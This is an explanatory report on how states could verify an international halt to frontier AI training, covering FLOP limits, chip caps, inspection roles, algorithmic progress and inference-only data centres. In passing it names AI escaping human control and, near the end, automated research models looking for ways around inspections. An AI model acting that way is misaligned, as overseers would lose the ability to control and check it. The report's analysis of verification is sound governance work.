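# Verifying an International Halt to Frontier AI Training: Compute Limits, Layered Checks and Inference-Only Data Centres

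## What does it mean to verify a halt in frontier AI training?

A halt in frontier AI training is an agreement between states to stop training AI models above a set limit. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, the kind that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Verifying a halt means checking that every party keeps to it, even one that wants to cheat and has a government's resources to do so. The United States and China matter most because their companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%. No halt is in force between them, but researchers have worked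 out in some detail how each country could check the other.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that determine the model's output for any input. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The model processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in its output and changes the weights slightly to make that error less likely. Inference is running the finished model without changing its weights. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the chips that produce the answer are doing inference.

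The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. One post-training method, reinforcement learning, matters a great deal for verification. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of code. A person or a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

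Generating those attempts is inference. It makes up a large fraction of reinforcement learning, according to the essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, so a data centre producing attempts for an unfinished model can look much like one serving customers. Data traffic can help distinguish training from inference, because chips that train a model together exchange large updates to the weights, while servers doing inference send and receive little more than text.

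Both activities use compute, the processing power of the chips. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a yardstick for other chips, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed, the run uses 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The drafters of an agreement can write a limit as a total number of FLOP.

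*Summary*, a 2026 overview of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants a halt, attributes much of the difficulty to the fact that most chips that run AI models can also train them. A government that bans large training runs therefore cannot take an operator's word that its chips are only doing inference. Manufacturers now sell more specialised hardware, which is less efficient at the other task but may still be able to do it. In April 2026 Google announced one chip for training and another for inference, but Vahdat wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads". MIRI expects that inference chips from smaller firms such as Groq would probably be poor at pre-training, but that a determined state might manage to use them anyway. It would prefer chips expressly designed to be unable to train.

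### Why the checks aim at chips

A frontier model also depends on data, algorithms, skilled staff and electricity, and an agreement could try to control any of these. Most proposals would control compute. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons for doing so.

Frontier training requires compute, and the amount it uses has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Large collections of chips are detectable because they sit in large buildings. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to deliver them, whereas anyone who holds a file of code or data can copy it for free. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Few firms make them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactured about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips when the brief came out,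 so an agreement could cover most of the supply with the cooperation of a few parties.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation RAND, makes the same choice by ruling out the alternatives. Electricity has too many other uses for an inspector to account for all of it. Stored data and algorithms take up so little space that finding them would require a far more intrusive search.

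Compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what worries people. MIRI calls it a useful but imperfect proxy, and the proxy has been getting worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use, and less from model size. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that a developer under inspection at home can rent a data centre in another country, so an agreement between two governments would have to cover third countries that host large sites.

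### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose data centres are being examined, and the verifier examines them. In a halt between the United States and China, each country would be both, though they could also give the verifier's job to a third party. Nuclear arms control has precedents for both arrangements. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's forces directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks many states on behalf of all.

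A prover first declares which large groups of chips it owns and what it is using them for. A data centre that it reports and opens to monitoring is called a declared site. The verifier then tests whether the declarations are true and complete. If the prover refuses access, the other side could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement, meaning the response to a violation, as a separate matter. Their methods cover only projects that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, because detecting smaller ones would mean prying into ordinary computers.

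To conclude that a halt is holding, the verifier must know where all the relevant chips are, confirm that those chips do only permitted work, and have reason to believe that AI is not advancing by some other route.

Inspectors can locate chips partly by comparing the number that factories made and sold with the number that countries have declared. Any shortfall in the declarations suggests hidden compute. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because many data centres train no AI and the supply chain for chips is narrow.

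A prover can cheat at declared sites in several ways. It can describe a job falsely, for instance by reporting a training run as customer service. It can describe a forbidden job truthfully and hope that nobody notices the breach. Or it can report most of its work accurately and omit the rest. For example, a site with 10,000 chips might declare inference that needs only 8,000 of them and train on the other 2,000. The verifier therefore has to confirm that each declared job took place as described and that the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done. It would have to do this while the prover guards its model weights and training code, which are among its most valuable secrets.

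Progress by other routes is harder to verify, and the framework of Baker and colleagues covers little besides large-scale compute. Better algorithms are the clearest example. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year (an invented rate, for illustration), then after three years a developer could train a model within a fixed limit that would once have required eight times as much compute. Developers can also spread a training run over many smaller sites. Distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can take so little data that some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can spread existing abilities to developers with few chips.

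For these reasons Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold AI below a fixed level of compute or ability indefinitely. They suggest that an agreement could last longer if it also restricted chip manufacturing and perhaps the most compute-intensive experiments on algorithms. These extra restrictions would have considerable drawbacks.

Strength at one of these tasks does not make up for weakness at another. If a verifier has a 90% chance of finding a hidden data centre and a 20% chance of noticing illicit training at a declared one, a sensible cheater will use the declared site and face about a 20% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might commit a small violation in each place, keeping each one below the threshold while the total exceeds it. They suggest a margin of safety, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

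### The trust problem

Two countries might both want a halt and still fail to get one. Suppose the United States and China rank the outcomes as in this table, which uses invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, the second is the Chinese payoff, and higher numbers are better.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

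Both governments prefer a mutual halt (3) to racing alone (2) or a mutual race (1), and the worst outcome for each is halting alone (0). If the American government puts the probability that China will halt at *p*, then halting is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Halting is the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. The two governments will therefore race if each thinks the other will probably race, even though both prefer a mutual halt. In this version of the problem, verification helps by making each government more confident that the other will halt.

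Each country might instead prefer to race while the other halts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the game with these preferences. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Confidence that the rival will halt is then no reason to halt, so verification has to make cheating worth less than halting. Suppose a verifier has probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing again, which leaves both with 1. The expected payoff from cheating is *d* + 4(1 − *d*), or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 from an honest halt once *d* exceeds one third. An imperfect check can therefore be enough, but the chance of detection it needs rises with the payoff for racing alone. If sole possession of a much stronger AI were worth 11 instead of 4,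 that chance would have to exceed 80%.

Detection also has to come in time. A check that takes six months is of little use against a three-month training run, and runs may get shorter. Vahdat describes Google's new training chip as a way to cut the development of a frontier model from months to weeks.

Countries have good reason to fear halting alone. If the danger is an AI system that escapes human control or helps terrorists build weapons, a country that stops by itself weakens its own industry and remains exposed to everyone else's systems, as Baker and colleagues point out. The same fear appears in company politics. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

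*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes a more hopeful argument. Mass unemployment, rogue AI agents and AI-assisted terrorism would hurt both countries wherever the AI came from, so each has a selfish reason to accept inspection of both. This is good reason to think a mutual halt is better for each country than a mutual race. It does less to settle whether a country would do even better by racing while the other halts, and how strong the checks must be depends heavily on the answer.

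### Halting, pacing and the open question

A halt differs from pacing, under which training continues but development is slower and supervised. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare for pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of ability arrives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that progress under pacing "will still seem fast". A halt is blunter but in one respect easier to check, because inspectors need only establish whether any training above the limit is going on, not how much or how quickly it improves the models.

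Verifying a halt would still be difficult, and specialists disagree widely about what is possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for verification hardware that rival states could rely on. Optimists thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it could not be done. An article in AI Frontiers argues that new hardware is unnecessary because human inspectors with full access to the laboratories would be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates other methods. It considers self-reported test results feasible within a year, though they provide very little confidence on their own, and estimates that proof that a developer trained, tested and deployed the same model would take one to four years. Whether a halt is a practical option for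 two governments that distrust each other depends on which of these checks they can make, how well, and how soon.

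## What would be banned, and where would the line be drawn?

What inspectors must check depends on what the two governments agree to ban. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement of fifteen articles by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because inspectors could not test for that directly, the draft sets its limits on training in FLOP. Any unauthorised training above those limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses for negotiators to revisit. The main ones are unchanged in their 2026 conference version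 and in MIRI's May 2026 summary.

### The limits on training

Under the draft, no member country may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or let anyone in its territory do so. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller runs don't have to be reported.

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot realistically stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from making large changes to them.

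These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned it. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Existing laws also set much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws put duties on developers above those thresholds but don't ban the training.

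Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and afterwards the dangerous model would already exist. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, either, so they chose a cautious compute limit because they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already possess, since it obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

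For a run in the middle band, the developer must submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, must hand over copies of the partly trained model on request, and must pause if the supervising body finds worrying abilities. That body can also exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The exemption is sensible but hard to police, because someone has to judge whether a large medical model is narrow enough to qualify.

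### The cap on unmonitored chips

A limit on FLOP would do little if developers could keep large numbers of chips unmonitored. The draft therefore requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared site. Two standard eight-H100 servers would stay within this threshold, but a third in the same building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

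Chips count as one group if they share a location, work together on a job, or have connections between servers that total more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, under monitoring, but smaller clusters may have to move into bigger facilities. The draft gives countries 120 days to finish, though its appendix allows two years to account for all clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

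The cap works by making an illegal run too slow. Sixteen H100s have a combined top speed of 16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 50% of that speed, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would take about 2,000 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run when the draft came out.

That last figure is the basis for a published objection that the cap is much stricter than necessary. The argument is that training at the scale of today's frontier has not caused a catastrophe, so the cap only has to keep that frontier out of reach for as long as the halt might last. If the halt lasted 50 years and better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of ten, to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a cluster would have to run at about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to finish within that time. This would take about 64 H100s, four times the cap.

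One reply is that H100s run about twice as fast in FP8, a lower-precision number format that developers now use for training, and the draft counts those operations in full. On that basis, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years and 64 chips in six months. A tenfold gain from algorithms is also a small allowance for 50 years, because algorithms improving threefold a year would reach it in just over two. The cap has already been raised, as the objector wants. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 chips is twice the number that the book called clearly safe.

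Most of this disagreement is about the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who accepts that limit has little room to raise the cap, but both numbers will seem needlessly low to people who think danger begins well above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit at 50% of their top FP8 speed. The times to 10²² and 10²⁴ come from Scher and colleagues, and the times to 10²³ follow from those.

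| H100 equivalents | To 10²² FLOP (permission needed) | To 10²³ FLOP (post-training ceiling) | To 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The cap protects the main ban much better than it protects the post-training ceiling, which sixteen unmonitored chips could exceed in about ten weeks. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips (bottom row) could in theory break the main ban in an afternoon, so monthly inspections would be no use there. This is one reason the draft requires continuous monitoring at declared sites.

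Scher and colleagues think the cap of 16 chips might have to fall to eight. But they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they chose 16 partly because caps become less practical to enforce as they get smaller.

### Who supervises, and who can change the numbers

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide only by consensus. Other countries would join the agreement later, and some might join the council. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept inspection without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The council would appoint a Director-General to lead a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, review training runs and test models day to day.

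The earlier *Tentative Draft of a Treaty* instead proposed a 15-member council that would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and take most decisions by majority vote. The newer arrangement is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, since neither can be outvoted. But a challenge inspection, meaning a visit at short notice to a suspicious site, needs the council's consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and could draw conclusions from the other's veto.

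The Technical Body may propose new FLOP thresholds or a new cap on chips, and either government may veto these too. In an emergency the Director-General can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Changes to the agreement's purposes or structure need a formal amendment, again by consensus. All members meet every three years to review how the agreement is working. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

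Scher and colleagues see consensus as a safeguard against pressure to relax the limits, but requiring it would make them equally hard to tighten. This is a serious drawback because an unchanged limit becomes weaker every year.

### How a fixed limit loosens

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data accounts for some of it, perhaps most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of two OpenAI models that took about the same compute to train. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

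Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about threefold a year by tracking the falling price of running openly available models at a given level of ability and removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

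Other estimates are far from this. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, gives much higher estimates. For each level of ability, the analysis fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In February 2026, Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, made a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

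All of these numbers are uncertain. Ho points out that some of the fitted lines are based on only a few models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure ability. But threefold is a fairly modest assumption for a compute limit, because the broader estimates are more relevant there. A developer who stays under the limit can benefit from better data and post-training as well as better algorithms.

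At that rate, training becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient in three years. A developer using the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP could then train a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the governments would have to divide it by 27.

| Gain per year | Estimate | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Limit needed to stand still |
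|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |
| 20× | MIRI | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

With a tenfold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall below 10²² FLOP within three years. The draft currently requires no report at that level. If the limit stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same tenfold gain would, after about two years and eight months, allow models as strong as one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. With a threefold yearly gain, that would take between five and six years.

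The cap on chips erodes in the same way. To stay equivalent, a cap of 16 H100s would have to fall by two-thirds each year, reaching about 0.6 of one H100 after three years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the power of most consumer computers, so the cap would fall to the level of an ordinary home computer in roughly four years. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

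A halt would probably slow this erosion itself, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. According to the Epoch AI article, experiments showed that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the apparent progress from new inventions may therefore be the growing benefit of a few old ones as developers used more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an extreme version, a model in which abilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become.

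This is encouraging for the drafters, but the evidence is limited. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed limit, and Ho notes that models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute. Researchers confined to small runs would also have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well at that scale.

Distillation also makes the line harder to draw, because a halt would leave the strongest existing models running and available to copy. In an early demonstration cited by Epoch AI, a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities using 3% of the training compute. Methods like this could quickly bring a permitted training run close to today's frontier, though not past it. That is a serious gap for a government worried about terrorists using today's best models, but Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned about superintelligence,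 so they see more danger in new training methods that go beyond the existing frontier.

### Keeping the limit tight

One remedy is to start low. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 500 times smaller than the largest training runs of late 2025, and Scher and colleagues intend part of that margin as a buffer against better algorithms. The margin is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on the rates above.

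Under the draft's second remedy, the Technical Body would keep testing models from the permitted middle band to learn what a given amount of training can produce, and would lower the thresholds as that amount produced more capable models. This is a sensible way to deal with such uncertain estimates, but either government can veto a lasting reduction. An emergency reduction expires after 30 days unless both governments approve it, and the thresholds then return to their old, looser level. Negotiators could reverse that default by adding to the draft an automatic yearly reduction that stays in force unless both governments agree to stop it.

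Lower thresholds also have practical problems. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and they consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable even if it were possible. They conclude that countries must also restrict research into more efficient training. Besides steady progress, they worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention of that kind might come with little warning. The list of approved techniques supports the restriction, because an unfamiliar method in a declared run is evidence that someone has done forbidden research. The list cannot help inspectors find such methods in runs below 10²² FLOP, because they do not see those runs.

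### Narrower rules

Governments that find a halt too drastic could choose a weaker rule. It would not necessarily be easier to verify.

Licensing would let training continue at any scale with official permission. MIRI's middle band is a licensing system, and governments could extend it to the frontier. Regulators would look at methods as well as FLOP, so they could respond to a more efficient algorithm without renegotiating a compute threshold. They would also need far more access than inspectors enforcing a ban, because they would have to examine the code and data of the world's most valuable projects and judge whether the result will be safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can make that judgement, because regulators know no better than developers how to align advanced AI with human values. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips and confirm that declared ones run only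 licensed jobs.

If a rule required approval before deployment, inspectors would test the finished model and then confirm that the model serving customers is the one they tested. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this confirmation is one to four years away. Nobody would have to police training, but the dangerous model could already exist, and its owner could use it privately for weapons design or AI research, or lose it to thieves. A rival government would worry about those uses, and a ban on public release would not prevent them. Scher and colleagues add that once such a model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive checks.

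The third option is a speed limit on AI research that AI systems themselves carry out. This is a form of pacing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a simple model of what it would involve. A country divides its compute between serving customers, research on making AI more capable, and research on making it safe. The pace of progress is then

pace = φ × (xK)^ε

where K is the country's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ is the productivity of that research, which rises as the AI doing it improves. The exponent ε is set at one half, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace.

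In this model, a speed limit has to keep tightening. Total compute doubles every six months, so a country must halve the share it gives to capability research every six months to hold research compute steady. Better AI also raises φ, and the model assumes that research on the same compute goes ten times as fast with a top-level system as with one that only automates coding. To cancel that factor of ten, the country would have to cut its research compute a hundredfold, because the pace of research depends on the square root of research compute.

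The checks would be correspondingly hard. An inspector would need to tell capability research from safety research on the same chips, though the two can involve very similar experiments. Both governments would also have to agree on φ, which nobody can measure directly. They would have little time to do so, because without restraint the first half of the model's progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

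## Why would a halt still allow inference, and what does that let through?

Governments that limit training must still decide what to do with the chips. They could destroy the chips and close the factories that make them, so that nobody has the hardware for a large training run. Or they could leave the chips in place and control how people use them. Most drafts, including MIRI's, take the second approach, in which data centres keep running existing models while inspectors check that nobody trains new ones.

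### Removing chips or restricting their use

The case for removing chips rests on breakout time, which is how long a country would take to build a dangerous AI after deciding to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country without chips or a chip industry might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. A country that still had a million H100s could do a training run ten times larger than any of late 2025 in about two months, assuming the chips ran at half their top FP8 speed. That would leave other governments very little time to intervene.

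Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, would be enough to stop a rogue state. The notes to the earlier draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly conclude that the extra breakout time does not clearly justify shutting off every AI chip.

That cost has become very large. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). Customers pay mainly to use finished models, so a full shutdown would end most of this income at once, but a halt in training would not. A halt would still hurt investors. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes most frontier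 developers as carrying more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate, and lenders expected better models in return.

A shutdown would also stop scientific and medical uses that have little to do with superintelligence. IFP, an American policy institute, criticises a recent proposal to ban AI data centres for this reason and calls the proposal potentially draconian. IFP would rather move computing power away from the riskiest research and towards inference and new applications, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

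Allowing inference also gives countries a reason to join. A member can keep its chips and earn money from them as long as it accepts supervision, much as a country without nuclear weapons can run a reactor if it admits international inspectors.

A middle course is to ban new chips and let people keep using the old ones. Fewer chips could then leak to secret projects, and the stock would soon shrink because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. *Article VI*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, treats this as a fallback in case governments cannot track new chips, since it would gradually lose the same benefits that a shutdown would. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories.

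### What "inference-only" can mean

"Inference-only" has three easily confused meanings in these proposals. It can mean that a data centre is allowed to run models but not to change their weights. That permission doesn't specify which models the operator may run or for what purpose.

Inference-only use can also be a claim for inspectors to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post by Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot verification system, gives the example of proving that a group of chips does inference and no training. It lists separately the claim that the chips are running one specific model that has passed certain tests. An operator running a secretly trained model would pass a check for training but fail a check on the model's identity.

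In its remaining sense, "inference-only" describes a form of access. A government or company sends queries to a model through an API, a connection between computer programs, and receives the outputs. The host keeps the weights and usually the chips. The customer cannot retrain the model directly, but it can collect outputs and use them for distillation. This arrangement restricts only the customer, so the host could still be training a stronger model.

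### Access as a reason to join

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so under a halt they would accept controls on chips and gain little besides safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that sharing AI resources could attract these countries, and that leading countries might also like the larger market. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits.

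MIRI suggests giving members of the coalition access to its computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Non-members would get no chips or chip-making equipment, and members could ban AI services imported from them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using chips as the reward by letting a state import advanced ones only if an international agency has certified its regulation of frontier AI.

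Access to models encourages countries to join the treaty only if non-members are denied it. Under the draft treaty, non-members could not buy chips, but they could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. The notes to Article VI mention that members could also bar them from renting chips or querying models. Unless members did so, a country could use the models without accepting inspections. But a ban would lose American and Chinese companies customers, and each government would be tempted to make exceptions for its friends. The two countries already compete over who gets access to their models. In June 2026 the G7 countries discussed "trusted partner" access to American models while China offered free AI to developing countries (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

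A host can also withdraw the service, as the United States showed in the same month. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence institute, says that Anthropic cut off every customer because the order was difficult to comply with. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*. Even so, countries that were counting on served access now know they can lose it quickly.

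RUSI expects such episodes to push countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A halt would rule out building a new frontier model, leaving only open-weight models, which were some way behind in mid-2026. In tests that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

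They recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access and run models on hardware they control. Negotiators could put both into a halt agreement, for instance by letting a licensed operator in each member country hold a copy of the weights. But each extra copy could be stolen and would add another site to inspect. These measures would also do little for China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Renting American models under a halt would come close to that.

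Users also have reason to worry about who reads their queries. The clearest example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for pacing rather than a halt, in which governments can monitor nearly all inference. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan caps fully private consumer inference, where the provider keeps no record of queries, at 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide. The cap for inference without such privacy is 100 billion, a million times higher.

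The critic also points out that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the agreement. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work with far more private inference, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives. Both claims may be right, but neither addresses the risk that governments drop the rules. Nothing in the plan's enforcement depends on privacy, so neither government would have much reason to punish the other for reading its own citizens' queries.

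### What inference can still advance

Even if every site runs only inference, AI can still improve in at least three ways: models can do AI research, produce training data, and get better results by computing for longer. An agreement could restrict which models run, what people use them for, or the total amount of inference.

| Rule | What a verifier must see | Automated AI research | Training data | Longer computation |
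|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved models | Test results, and evidence that the site runs the tested weights | Works if approved models are poor at research | Stops attempts by an unfinished model, but not distillation | Little effect |
| Approved uses | Queries and outputs, or the results of a trusted filter | Targets it directly, but users can disguise the work | Weak unless the verifier can follow the outputs | Stops only forbidden tasks |
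| Cap on total inference | Number of chips and how heavily they are used | Weak unless the cap is very low | Limits bulk production | Limits it directly |

Automated research is the most serious of the three. The draft treaty allows inference partly because, according to its notes, existing models did not obviously seem able, as of August 2025, to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is harder to maintain now. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. It also cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. However, independent tests by Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration in overall progress by August 2026, so the effect of automated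 research on frontier AI is still uncertain.

A halt would slow automated researchers too, since many ideas can only be tested with training runs. But models could still run experiments below the reporting threshold, improve the software that runs other models, or look for ways around the inspections. Article VIII from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict much of this work, including work on making frontier AI more efficient to develop or use.

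Someone would have to read the queries to enforce that through a rule on uses. A request to speed up matrix arithmetic might come from a weather forecaster or from a secret AI project, and a careful cheat would split the project into innocent-looking pieces. AI companies already screen queries for attempts to make biological weapons, but the drafters are unsure how comprehensive this screening is or whether it would keep working as models improve. They also expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centres, where a government would probably put its forbidden research.

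A rule limiting what models can do avoids the need to read queries. In *AI 2040*, publicly released models are supposed to be bad at AI research. This has a commercial drawback, because a model that is good at AI research is probably also good at programming in general, which customers pay for. The rule would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

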